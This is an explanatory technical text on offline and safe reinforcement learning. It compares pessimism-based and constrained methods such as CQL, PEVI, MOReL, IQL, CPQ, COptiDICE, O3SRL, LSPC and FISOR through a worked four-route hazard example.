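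CQL helped most on mixed data. On a dataset that combined random and expert behaviour from a simulated walking robot, it scored 91, while the best of the five methods it was compared with scored 2.7. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods.

### Deductions that shrink with more data

Rare actions in the data can also mislead a learner. Suppose one action is worth 1 on average and the data contains 100 tries of it. Ten other actions are worth 0, and the data contains one try of each. If the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten single rewards averages 1.54. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose one of the ten actions worth 0 about 82 percent of the time.

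Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last step of the episode and subtracts a measure of uncertainty from every estimate. With a table, the deduction is

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{n(s,a) + 1}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the data shows action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ sets the strength. With $b = 3$, the good action loses 0.3 and each single try loses 2.12. The learner then picks a worthless action less than 3 percent of the time.

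Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the sum of the deductions along the best policy's trajectory. This bound doesn't depend on how well the data covers anything else. For environments with a linear structure, they also prove that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the problem's dimension and length. But if the best route is missing from the data, as Door is, the guarantee is very weak.

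### Ignorance as a hazard region

MOReL, short for model-based offline reinforcement learning, treats unfamiliar state-action pairs as a hazard region. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) first fit a model of the environment to the data. They mark a state-action pair as unknown if they can't guarantee that the model is accurate there. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, where the agent receives $-\kappa$ at each step. The agent then plans in this modified model. Thomas and colleagues represented real hazards in the same way.

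With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 10$, an unknown action with no immediate reward is worth

$$-\frac{0.9 \times 10}{1 - 0.9} = -90.$$

The choice of $\kappa$ determines how the agent weighs missing data against a known hazard. If the dataset contained only Through, a hazard penalty above 99 would make Through worth less than −90, and the agent would choose an unknown route instead.

In practice nobody can check the model's accuracy away from the data, so Kidambi and colleagues train four models and mark a state-action pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. This lets the agent use actions that are not in the data, as long as the predictions for them agree. If the predictions agreed on where Door and Ledge lead, and the reward function penalized hazards, the planner could predict the penalty on Ledge and take Door, the best of the four routes. This depends on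 the predictions being correct, and models trained on the same data can make the same error.

MOReL's construction is still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the canonical method of its kind. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but gives it a reward of zero, so an imagined episode ends when it reaches a state the data does not cover. This deters the agent as long as the routes the data covers have positive value. If hazard penalties or per-step penalties gave all of those routes negative value, ending the episode at zero would be better than following any of them, and the agent would seek out states the data does not cover.

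### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never asking for the value of an unlogged action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the target with a learned state value $V(s')$, which estimates how good the better logged actions are. They fit $V$ by expectile regression, which minimises an asymmetric squared error,

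$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)\big|\, u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the ordinary mean. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to actions worth more than $V$, which pulls $V$ towards the value of the best logged action. If half the trips go Through, worth 9, and half go Around, worth 7.29, then $V$ is 8.15 for $\tau = 0.5$, 8.49 for $\tau = 0.7$ and 8.83 for $\tau = 0.9$.

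A second loss moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two losses separate because outcomes can be random. A single asymmetric loss covering both actions and outcomes would overrate actions that ended well by luck, such as a risky move that sometimes succeeds in a hazardous environment. The final policy copies the logged actions, with weights proportional to $\exp(\eta\,(Q - V))$, so better actions count for more.

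*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau$ as controlling optimism within the data, and gives 0.7 as a value that balances good actions against noise. Too much optimism can lower returns even within the data. In tests in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting $\tau$ too high cut IQL's total return by 16 percent.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

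All of these methods measure how much data there is, not how much danger. Suppose the dataset contains 9,999 trips Through and 3 trips Around, and the network overestimates Ledge at 9.5, as before. The table applies the count-based deduction once, to the choice of route, with $b = 10$. Jin and colleagues, who assume rewards between 0 and 1, also raise negative estimates to zero, but the example omits that step.

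| Route | Trips in the data | Network's estimate | Deduction | Result, no hazard penalty | Result, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 9,999 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Around | 3 | 7.29 | 5 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Door | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Ledge | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without any hazard labels, an agent that trusted the network would take Ledge. The pessimistic agent rejects Ledge and Door because it has no data on either, and takes Through, which is also hazardous but appears in the data. More trips Around in the data would not change this choice, since Around is worth at most 7.29.

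The last column is more worrying because the designer has marked the hazard and chosen a penalty well above the threshold of 1.71. Around is now truly better by 3.29, but the agent still takes Through because it has so little data on Around. It would switch to Around if the penalty exceeded 6.61, or if the penalty stayed at 5 and the data included at least eight trips Around. PEVI actually makes its deduction at every step, which counts against longer routes. If every step along Around had a count of 3, the discounted deductions would add up to 17.2, and the penalty would have to exceed 18.7. Safe detours are often longer and rarer than the risky shortcut, so this bias could be common.

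CQL can go wrong in the same way, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix it, because at a fixed $\alpha$ its deduction depends on the proportions in the data, not the counts. Suppose 1 percent of trips take Around, $\alpha = 1$ and the hazard penalty is 5. The policy that maximises CQL's conservative estimate then takes Around on only 2.6 percent of trips. It takes Around every time only if the penalty is at least 201.7.

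Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) formalize the distinction in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem in which every state-action pair has a cost of 1 if it is outside the data and 0 if it is inside. This hidden cost can stand in for a real safety cost when the data contains only safe states. If the data includes Through, however, the hazard also has a hidden cost of 0.

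Designers can train a model to avoid both hazardous and unfamiliar states. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, learn a safety score for states and use it to correct another controller's actions. One part of their loss lowers the scores of states labelled unsafe. Another lowers the scores of states that a learned model predicts after randomly chosen actions, so that unfamiliar states score lower than familiar ones even if both are safe. The designer can weight the two parts separately, but because both affect the same score, the designer can't tell from a low score whether a state is dangerous or merely unfamiliar. Methods that learn a separate cost can instead overestimate that cost for unfamiliar actions.

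Even with abundant data, an agent can also miss a hazard that is present only some of the time. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies data pooled from several environments, with no record of which environment each trip came from. PEVI then converges to the best policy for the average environment. If Through crossed a hazard with a penalty of 5 in one environment out of ten, its average value would be 8.5, and the agent would take it in all ten. The deduction wouldn't prevent this, because it depends only on the number of trips.

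### How much pessimism is too much?

Critics argue that pessimism makes agents needlessly cautious, and there is evidence for this. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random data grew. CQL's formula suggests a reason, since it deducts more from the values of actions that are rarer in the data, and adding random data makes good actions rarer. The paper proposes a tolerance that lets the policy depart further from the behaviour policy. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) calls PEVI's deduction overly pessimistic and proposes a smaller one that accounts for how much outcomes vary. In a small constructed environment, this method outperformed PEVI, by a wider margin in longer tasks, but it beat methods with no pessimism only when the dataset was large.

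Dropping pessimism altogether is risky, however. When Kidambi and colleagues ran their planner without the HALT state, it did about as well as earlier offline methods at first. But on three of the four simulated robots, its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the model.

In the four-route example, an agent can be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough. With a hazard penalty of 5 and the counts in the table, the agent takes Ledge if $b$ is below 4.4 and Through if $b$ is above 6.7. It takes Around, the only safe route in the data, only for values in between. With 99 trips Around instead of 3, the safe range widens to between 2.5 and 36.6. Collecting more data on safe routes therefore makes the exact value of $b$ matter much less, while collecting more on Through makes little difference. No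 value of $b$ leads the agent to Door, because Door and Ledge get the same deduction and the network's value estimate for Ledge is higher.

IQL is a milder alternative because it has no separate deduction for rarity, though rare actions still start with little weight in the policy. In the dataset where 1 percent of trips go Around, with the same penalty of 5, if IQL has learned the values of both routes exactly, its policy takes Around on 21 percent of trips with $\eta = 1$ and on 99.5 percent with $\eta = 3$. Raising $\eta$ makes the policy rely more on the learned values, which may be wrong when the log contains only a few trips Around.

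## Constraints learned from cost labels

When a dataset records costs separately from rewards, the algorithm can find the penalty that enforces a cost limit $l$. Offline, the policy must also stay close to the data. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; V_r^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(s) \le l \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \varepsilon.$$

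$V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted reward and cost of following $\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from the behaviour policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours actions that are rare in the data.

The cost limit can conflict with the limit $\varepsilon$ on divergence from the data. Suppose 90 percent of logged trips go Through, at a cost of 1 each, and the cost limit is 0.2. A policy that meets the cost limit takes Through on at most 20 percent of trips, so its divergence from the data is at least 1.36. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that, no policy satisfies both constraints. Xu and colleagues raise this objection to just adding a cost limit to an offline algorithm. Deleting the unsafe trips from the data would remove the conflict, but it would also delete high-reward transitions that the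 agent could have combined with safe ones.

### The cost critic and the multiplier

The cost critic $Q_c$ learns from its own Bellman equation:

$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s',a')\right].$$

The usual way to enforce the limit is to fold it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; V_r^\pi - \lambda \left(V_c^\pi - l\right).$$

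With $\lambda$ held fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda + \rho\,(V_c^\pi - l)\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is under it.

On the two logged routes, a policy that goes Through with probability $q$ has an expected return of $7.29 + 1.71q$ and an expected cost of $q$. Under a cost limit of 0.2, the best choice is $q = 0.2$, which gives an expected return of 7.632. The multiplier at this solution is 1.71, because each extra unit of permitted cost would raise the expected return by 1.71. A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this mixture, because the agent switches completely from one route to the other when the penalty crosses 1.71.

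The multiplier update achieves the 20 percent rate only on average. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\rho = 0.5$ and the agent switches to the best route after every update, the multiplier rises by 0.4 per round while the agent goes Through, until it reaches 2.0. The agent then goes Around, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 per round. At 1.7 the agent goes Through once more, which raises the multiplier to 2.1. The cycle then repeats, with the agent going Through in exactly one round out of five. The policies therefore meet the limit when averaged over rounds, but each of them either always crosses the hazard or never does.

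This complicates the choice of which policy to deploy. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average of all the policies approaches the solution, but its method returns only the last policy because storing them all would take too much memory. Neural-network policies change gradually, so the last one may itself be a mixture, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is the right mixture.

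### Costs should err upwards

An error in the reward estimates does no harm if it leaves the actions in the right order. If a network rates every route 2 too high, the agent still picks the same one. But the algorithm compares cost estimates with a fixed limit, so their absolute values matter. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) uses this difference to explain why policies that satisfy a limit according to the data can exceed it when deployed.

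A conservative estimate for an unseen action is low for reward but high for cost. If nobody in the data ever took Ledge, a cost critic may well estimate its cost as zero, and the constraint then does nothing to keep the agent from taking it. Training makes such errors more likely to matter, because a policy under a cost limit favours actions with low estimated costs, some of which are low only because the critic has underestimated them.

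Xu and colleagues use the lower of two critics' estimates for rewards but not for costs, where the lower estimate would be less cautious. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains its cost values with an asymmetric loss meant to prevent underestimates. A method can also train a single critic on $r - \lambda c$, since a low estimate is then cautious about both reward and cost. It still needs some estimate of the policy's cost to decide whether to raise or lower $\lambda$.

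Letting an agent collect its own data does not necessarily prevent constraint violations. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) attributes violations in agents that practise online but reuse old experience to biased estimates of cumulative cost and exploration that ignores costs. An offline learner avoids the second cause.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

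Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), a three-step algorithm from Xu and colleagues, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe by raising their estimated cost. MOReL does something similar but penalises the reward instead.

The first step detects unfamiliar actions with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data into a short code and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a state and action into a normal distribution over codes, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder recovers the action from the state and a code. Training favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ samples actions from the current policy and flags those whose code distribution diverges from the standard normal by at least a threshold $d$. For a code with a single number, the divergence is

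$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.9$, an action with $\mu = 0.2$ scores 0.03 and one with $\mu = 3$ scores 4.5, so a threshold of 1 flags only the second. But the encoder trains only on logged actions, so an unfamiliar action may not get a distant code.

The second step raises the cost of the flagged actions, whose distribution is $\nu$, by training the cost critic on

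$$\min_{Q_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big] - \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right].$$

The second term mirrors the one that conservative Q-learning uses to push values down. It applies only to flagged actions, because raising the cost of everything the policy does would make its familiar, safe actions look dangerous too. An automatic rule stops increasing $\alpha$ once the flagged actions' average cost passes 1.5 times the limit. Like the proof for conservative Q-learning, the proof that this works assumes that every flagged action appears in the data, so it doesn't cover Door or Ledge.

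In the third step, CPQ masks every action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit by counting its value as zero. The reward critic's target becomes

$$r + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a') \le l\big) \, Q_r(s',a')\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximises the masked value in the same way. Xu and colleagues first tried a Lagrange multiplier at this point, but it worked poorly with the altered cost critic, whose inflated costs tend to spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data.

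In the four-route example with a limit of 0.2, CPQ would raise the costs of Door and Ledge to about 0.3. Through has a cost of 1 and Around has a cost of 0, so only Around is within the limit. Masking leaves Around's value at 7.29 and sets the other three to zero, so the agent takes Around on every trip. Its return is 7.29, compared with 7.632 for the best mixture, because CPQ checks each action's cost separately and masks Through even if the agent would take it only rarely. CPQ is therefore stricter here than the soft constraint it is meant to satisfy.

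Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, using motor torque as the cost, with a limit of 30. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods. Its cost sometimes fell below the limit, which they attribute to the autoencoder mistakenly flagging familiar actions. Le and colleagues' earlier algorithm, adapted to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots.

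### The mask fails when rewards are negative

A masked value of zero is pessimistic only if no action can be worth less than zero. This holds for Xu and colleagues, who define rewards as between 0 and a maximum. Papers with similar constructions state the condition explicitly. *SCPO* (2023), which cancels the rewards of unsafe behaviour, assumes that rewards are never negative. *RECREG* (2026) relies on the same property to show that an agent prefers safe actions when unsafe ones are worth zero.

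Many tasks break the condition, for example by charging the agent for every step. Suppose the four routes have no reward at the goal and a reward of −1 per step. Around is then worth

$$-(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = -3.439,$$

while the mask gives Through, Door and Ledge a value of zero. The agent now prefers exactly the routes that the mask should exclude. The error also spreads backwards through the Bellman target, so that earlier states look attractive if they lead to masked actions. It resembles the agent in the section on penalties that ends an episode in the hazard to escape its step penalties, but here the safety mechanism itself creates the incentive.

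Xu and colleagues' pseudocode for CPQ applies the mask without shifting negative rewards, so anyone who reuses the algorithm should check both the rewards in the dataset and how the code handles them. Adding a constant to every reward until none is negative is one fix, but it can change the task when episodes differ in length. In the example, adding 1 per step makes every route worth zero and removes any reason to finish quickly. A better fix is to replace the mask's zero with $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the lowest value any action could have. In the example, this is −10, which puts every masked route below Around. If rewards are non-negative, the original zero is already low enough.

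### BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE

BCQ-Lagrangian combines offline and constrained learning more directly, by adding a cost critic and a multiplier to BCQ, the algorithm from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Xu and colleagues found that its performance zigzagged during training. The related BEAR-Lagrangian did worse because it has one multiplier for cost and another for closeness to the data. Raising either multiplier caused a violation of the other's constraint, so the two rose in turn until the reward had little influence on training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also calls BCQ-Lagrangian unstable, because the multiplier is hard to tune, and criticizes CPQ similarly.

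COptiDICE replaces the separate training of critic, policy and multiplier with one minimisation problem. Lee and colleagues learn a weight $w(s,a)$ for each logged state and action, equal to how often the new policy would visit the pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. If half the logged trips go Through, a weight of 0.4 on Through and 1.6 on Around describes a policy that goes Through 20 percent of the time. Its expected cost is the weighted average of the logged costs, $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$. The calculation doesn't need the value of any action missing from the data.

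A weighted average from limited data can still be too low, so COptiDICE applies the limit to an upper estimate: the highest cost possible if the true distribution is within a set divergence $\epsilon$ of the logged one. Suppose 10 percent of logged trips along some route enter a hazard. If each trip counts as one sample, a divergence of about 0.012 is enough to raise that to 15 percent. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the policy more cautious.

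Lee and colleagues tested this in 10,000 runs, each with a small random environment and a cost limit of 0.1. Staying close to the data helped keep costs down when the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09. When that policy had a cost of 0.11, staying close made the learned policy more likely to exceed the limit, and only the version with the upper estimate generally met it.

The upper estimate has not reliably kept costs within the limit on harder tasks. Chemingui and colleagues found that COptiDICE exceeded a strict cost limit of 5 on seven of eight simulated robot tasks, by factors of 3 to 17. One possible reason is that the limit applies to the weights, while the deployed policy is a network trained to copy the weighted actions. The upper estimate doesn't account for any mismatch between the two.

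### Choosing the multiplier with a bandit

Chemingui and colleagues call their own method O3SRL, for online optimization for offline safe reinforcement learning. "Online" refers to the way it adjusts the multiplier, since the data stay fixed. Instead of moving $\lambda$ up and down continuously, it chooses among a few values, usually five between 0 and 5. It then trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the modified reward

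$$r' = r - \lambda\left(c - (1-\gamma)\,l\right),$$

where the last term spreads the cost limit over the steps of an episode.

A bandit algorithm, which learns how often to pick each of several options, chooses the multiplier $\lambda$. It favours multipliers that lower the current policy's value under the modified reward. With a cost limit of 0.2, a policy that always goes Through has value $9 - 0.8\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda = 5$, so the bandit shifts towards heavy penalties. A policy that always goes Around has value $7.29 + 0.2\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, so the bandit shifts towards lighter ones. The bandit updates its choice after every ten training steps. It needs only a noisy estimate of the policy's value under the modified reward, so the policy's cost does not have to be evaluated separately in each round, but errors about cost can still affect that estimate.

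A test on a simulated drone shows why adjusting the multiplier helps. With a cost limit of 40, five fixed multipliers gave total costs of about 91, 88, 75, 3 and 0. None came close to the limit because the cost dropped from 75 to 3 between two neighbouring values, much as the four-route agent switches at 1.71. O3SRL, which adjusts the multiplier, reached a cost of 34 and a normalised reward of 0.65, compared with a reward of 0.52 for the best fixed value that met the limit.

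With the limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. With a limit of 10, it stayed within the limit on six of seven further tasks. Its rewards were usually among the highest of the safe methods, though on some tasks others scored clearly higher. With a simulated ant, for example, O3SRL scored 0.33 and another safe method scored 0.43.

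The range of multipliers matters more than the theory of Chemingui and colleagues suggests. They argue that an upper bound on $\lambda$ loses nothing, because any solution with a positive multiplier is also a solution with a multiplier of 1. This is false in the four-route example, where Through is still worth more than Around when $\lambda = 1$. The bound also mattered in their experiments, where costs on three tasks were 7 to 13 times the limit with a maximum of 2 but within the limit with a maximum of 5. A designer who doesn't know how much reward a policy can gain by entering the hazard can't be sure that 5 is high enough.

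### Learning a space of safe actions

Koirala and colleagues avoid the multiplier altogether. Their method, LSPC, first trains a variational autoencoder to copy logged actions, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\left(\eta\,(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))\right),$$

so that cheaper actions count for more. If half the trips go Through and half go Around, a weight setting of $\eta = 3$ reduces the share of Through in the copied behaviour to 4.7 percent. Codes near the centre of the autoencoder's range should then produce common, low-cost actions. A policy called LSPC-S samples from this central region. A second, LSPC-O, has a further network that picks the code with the highest expected reward inside the region.

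LSPC-O doesn't use the limit $l$ in training, so it can't take advantage of a high limit to gain more reward. The designer can only make the permitted region larger or smaller. But the reward objective can't override the cost objective, as it can when a multiplier is too small.

LSPC-O kept its average cost within the limit on all 28 test tasks, and it often earned more reward than the other safe methods. LSPC-S, intended to be more cautious, exceeded the limit on one task, with a simulated walking robot. LSPC-O was safe but did nothing useful on two tasks in which a car must press buttons, where its normalised rewards were slightly negative.

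The method's theory supports these results only weakly. Koirala and colleagues describe the asymmetric loss for $V_c$ as a guard against underestimating cost. As written, however, the loss penalises overestimates more than underestimates, so it pulls $V_c$ towards the lowest cost among the logged actions. If Through and Around are equally common and the asymmetry is 0.7, $V_c$ is 0.3, below the average cost of 0.5. This suits LSPC-S, which favours low-cost actions anyway, but it can understate the cost of LSPC-O, which favours high-reward actions.

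The paper also bounds how far the learned policy can exceed the limit. The bound depends on two divergences, one between the learned policy and the safe policy and one between the safe policy and the best policy, and includes a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, that factor is 20,000, while the total discounted cost can't exceed 100. If the two divergences are equal, the bound is useful only when both are below about 0.0000125.

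### Why small cost errors make agents reckless or timid

Small errors in a cost critic add up over an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is wrong by 0.002 at every step is wrong by 0.2 in total, which equals the limit in the four-route example. The effect of this error depends on whether some of the agent's available policies still appear to meet the limit and others to exceed it.

Suppose the critic estimates the cost of Around at 0.25 instead of 0. Every logged route then seems to break the limit, so the multiplier rises at each update and never falls. With a step size of 0.5, it rises by at least 0.025 each time and reaches 100 within 4,000 updates. At that point, an error of 0.05 in the cost critic changes the combined value by 5, which is more than the difference between Through and Around. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which in many tasks is standing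 still. If instead the critic estimates the riskiest policy's cost at 0.19 when it is really 0.39, every policy seems safe, so the multiplier falls to zero and the agent maximizes reward alone.

*Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that systematic errors in value estimates change the balance between reward and cost, so that the agent overemphasises one of them. Periodically resetting the networks reduced the problem. CPQ has no multiplier for cost in its policy update, but its mask cuts off abruptly at the cost limit. If the limit is 0.2, an action with an estimated cost of 0.19 keeps its full value, while one at 0.21 loses all of it.

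CPQ's results in later tests fit this account. In the experiments of Koirala and colleagues, it hardly moved on simulated driving tasks, with an average normalised reward of −0.06, but incurred 3.5 times the permitted cost on a set of robot tasks. CPQ can also stay within the limit in one run and far exceed it in another on the same task. Chemingui and colleagues trained it three times on data from a simulated drone, changing only the random seed, and its cost averaged 2.35 times the limit with a standard deviation of 4.08. Since costs can't be negative, the spread can be this large only if two runs had almost no cost and the third had about seven times the limit.

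Newer methods show the same pattern. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which gives the cost limit to the policy and critics as an input, warns that unfamiliar states and actions lead to either violations or excessive caution. In tests by Chemingui and colleagues, one of this method's three runs on a ball-rolling task must have had about 30 times the permitted cost, while the other two had almost none. O3SRL's average cost on the drone task was within the limit, but the spread implies that one run had about twice the permitted cost. An average over three runs can therefore hide a policy that is too unsafe to deploy, though these figures don't prove that the cost critic was at fault.

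The critic's accuracy also depends on how the data record costs. If a log marks only the final crash, every earlier step has a cost of zero and gives the critic little to learn from. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the cost of a crash over the preceding steps, according to how much each one raised the chance of a violation. Each trajectory's total cost stays the same, so the best policy doesn't change, but the critic gets a signal at every step. This argument uses undiscounted costs, since with discounting a cost would count for more when moved to an earlier step.

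Some designs tolerate a poor cost critic better. *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses its critic to determine which states are still within a given cost budget. When the critic was deliberately degraded, violations rose only slightly.

### The four routes under four methods

The table compares the methods on the four routes. It assumes plenty of data on Through and Around, and a network that overestimates Ledge at 9.5, as before. The cost critic estimates zero cost for both unlogged routes unless pessimism raises the estimate. The cost limit is 0.2 and applies to each route separately, as in CPQ.

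| Method | Through | Around | Door | Ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 alone | 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9.5 | Ledge (hazard) |
| Pessimism alone | 9 | 7.29 | excluded | excluded | Through (hazard) |
| Constraint alone | excluded | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9.5 | Ledge (hazard) |
| Constraint with pessimism | excluded | 7.29 | excluded | excluded | Around (safe) |

The penalty and the constraint fail in the same way, because no logged trip shows that Ledge crosses a hazard. If the network had estimated Ledge at 8 instead of 9.5, both methods would have chosen Door, the best route, but only by luck. A penalty combined with pessimism would also choose Around if there were enough data on that route. If the limit of 0.2 applied to the average over trips, the constraint with pessimism would take Through on a fifth of trips and return 7.632.

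By choosing Around instead of Door, which would have returned 8.1, the agent loses 0.81 per trip. Adjusting the limit or the multiplier can't recover this loss, because the agent can't distinguish Door from Ledge using the data it has. Enough logged trips through Door would let it distinguish them.

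## States from which a hazard can no longer be avoided

An agent can be outside every hazard region and still be unable to avoid one. For example, a vehicle moving along a line at speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration of 1 needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop. If a hazard region begins at position 10, a vehicle at position 4 with speed 3 can stop at 8.5. With speed 4, it can't stop before 12, so it enters the hazard two time units later, still moving at speed 2. In both cases the vehicle starts 6 units from the hazard and has incurred no cost. A rule that forbids only actions leading straight into the hazard would not forbid anything until braking could no longer keep the vehicle out.

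### Two ways to measure what lies ahead

The vehicle's feasible region, from which some policy can avoid the hazard for ever, consists of the states with $x + v^2/2 \le 10$, so the highest safe speed at position 4 is about 3.46. Control theorists find such regions with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives each state the smallest achievable worst violation:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t).$$

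The signed violation function $h$ is positive inside the hazard. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the corresponding value of taking action $a$ first and then following the safest policy. The alternative to $V_h^*$ is the lowest achievable cumulative cost, $V_c^*(s) = \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]$, which is zero for a feasible state. With $h = x - 10$, the two state values compare as follows at position 4.

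| Speed | Earliest stop | $h$ now | $V_h^*$ | $V_c^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8.5 | −6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 9.78 | −6 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 3.6 | 10.48 | −6 | 0.48 | positive |
| 4.0 | 12 | −6 | 2 | positive |

With exact values, either function gives the right boundary. A learned $V_c$ has the same problem as a cost limit of exactly zero, since an output of 0.01 at speed 3 is enough to place the vehicle outside the boundary. Raising the threshold to 0.05 would allow for that error, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it would also admit a state from which a cost of 1 is certain 300 steps later. $V_h$ can be wrong by up to 1.5 at speed 3 without changing the classification, although it also has little margin near the boundary.

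### Learning the region from logged transitions

Zheng and colleagues brought this idea to offline learning in 2024 with a method called FISOR. It learns $Q_h$ by moving it towards the target of the feasible Bellman operator,

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

The maximum propagates the worst future violation back to earlier states. Discounting makes repeated updates converge, and the solution approaches the undiscounted $Q_h^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

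$V_h(s')$ should be the minimum of $Q_h(s',a')$ over actions, but that minimum would favour unlogged actions whose danger the network underestimates. FISOR therefore reverses the expectile regression of implicit Q-learning and fits $V_h$ to logged actions only, by minimising

$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, actions safer than the current $V_h$ get nine times the weight of more dangerous ones, so $V_h$ moves towards the value of the safest logged action.

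The policy's objective then depends on where the agent is. Inside the feasible region, it maximises reward using only actions with $Q_h \le 0$. Outside, where every policy eventually violates the constraint, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation. If the policy must also stay close to the data, the solution is a weighted copy of the behaviour policy, $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, with

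$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 (Q_r - V_r)\big)\,\mathbb{1}(Q_h \le 0) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0, \\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 (Q_h - V_h)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

The reward values $Q_r$ and $V_r$ come from ordinary implicit Q-learning. Neither set of values depends on the policy, so FISOR has no multiplier to balance. A diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, learns the weighted copy. At deployment it proposes 16 actions and the agent executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

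### FISOR's results in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from Liu and colleagues' DSRL benchmark, with cost limits of 10 on the harder robot tasks and 5 elsewhere. Of the seven methods tested, only FISOR kept its average cost within the limit on every task. It had the highest reward among methods that met the limit on 20 tasks, and on seven of those it was the only method to do so. On simulated driving, FISOR averaged a normalised reward of 0.36 with a cost of 0.25 times the limit. BCQ-Lagrangian scored 0.59, but its cost was 7.48 times the limit, while CPQ was safe but hardly moved. FISOR did almost nothing useful on some tasks, including a swimming robot (−0.04) and a car that presses buttons (−0.02).

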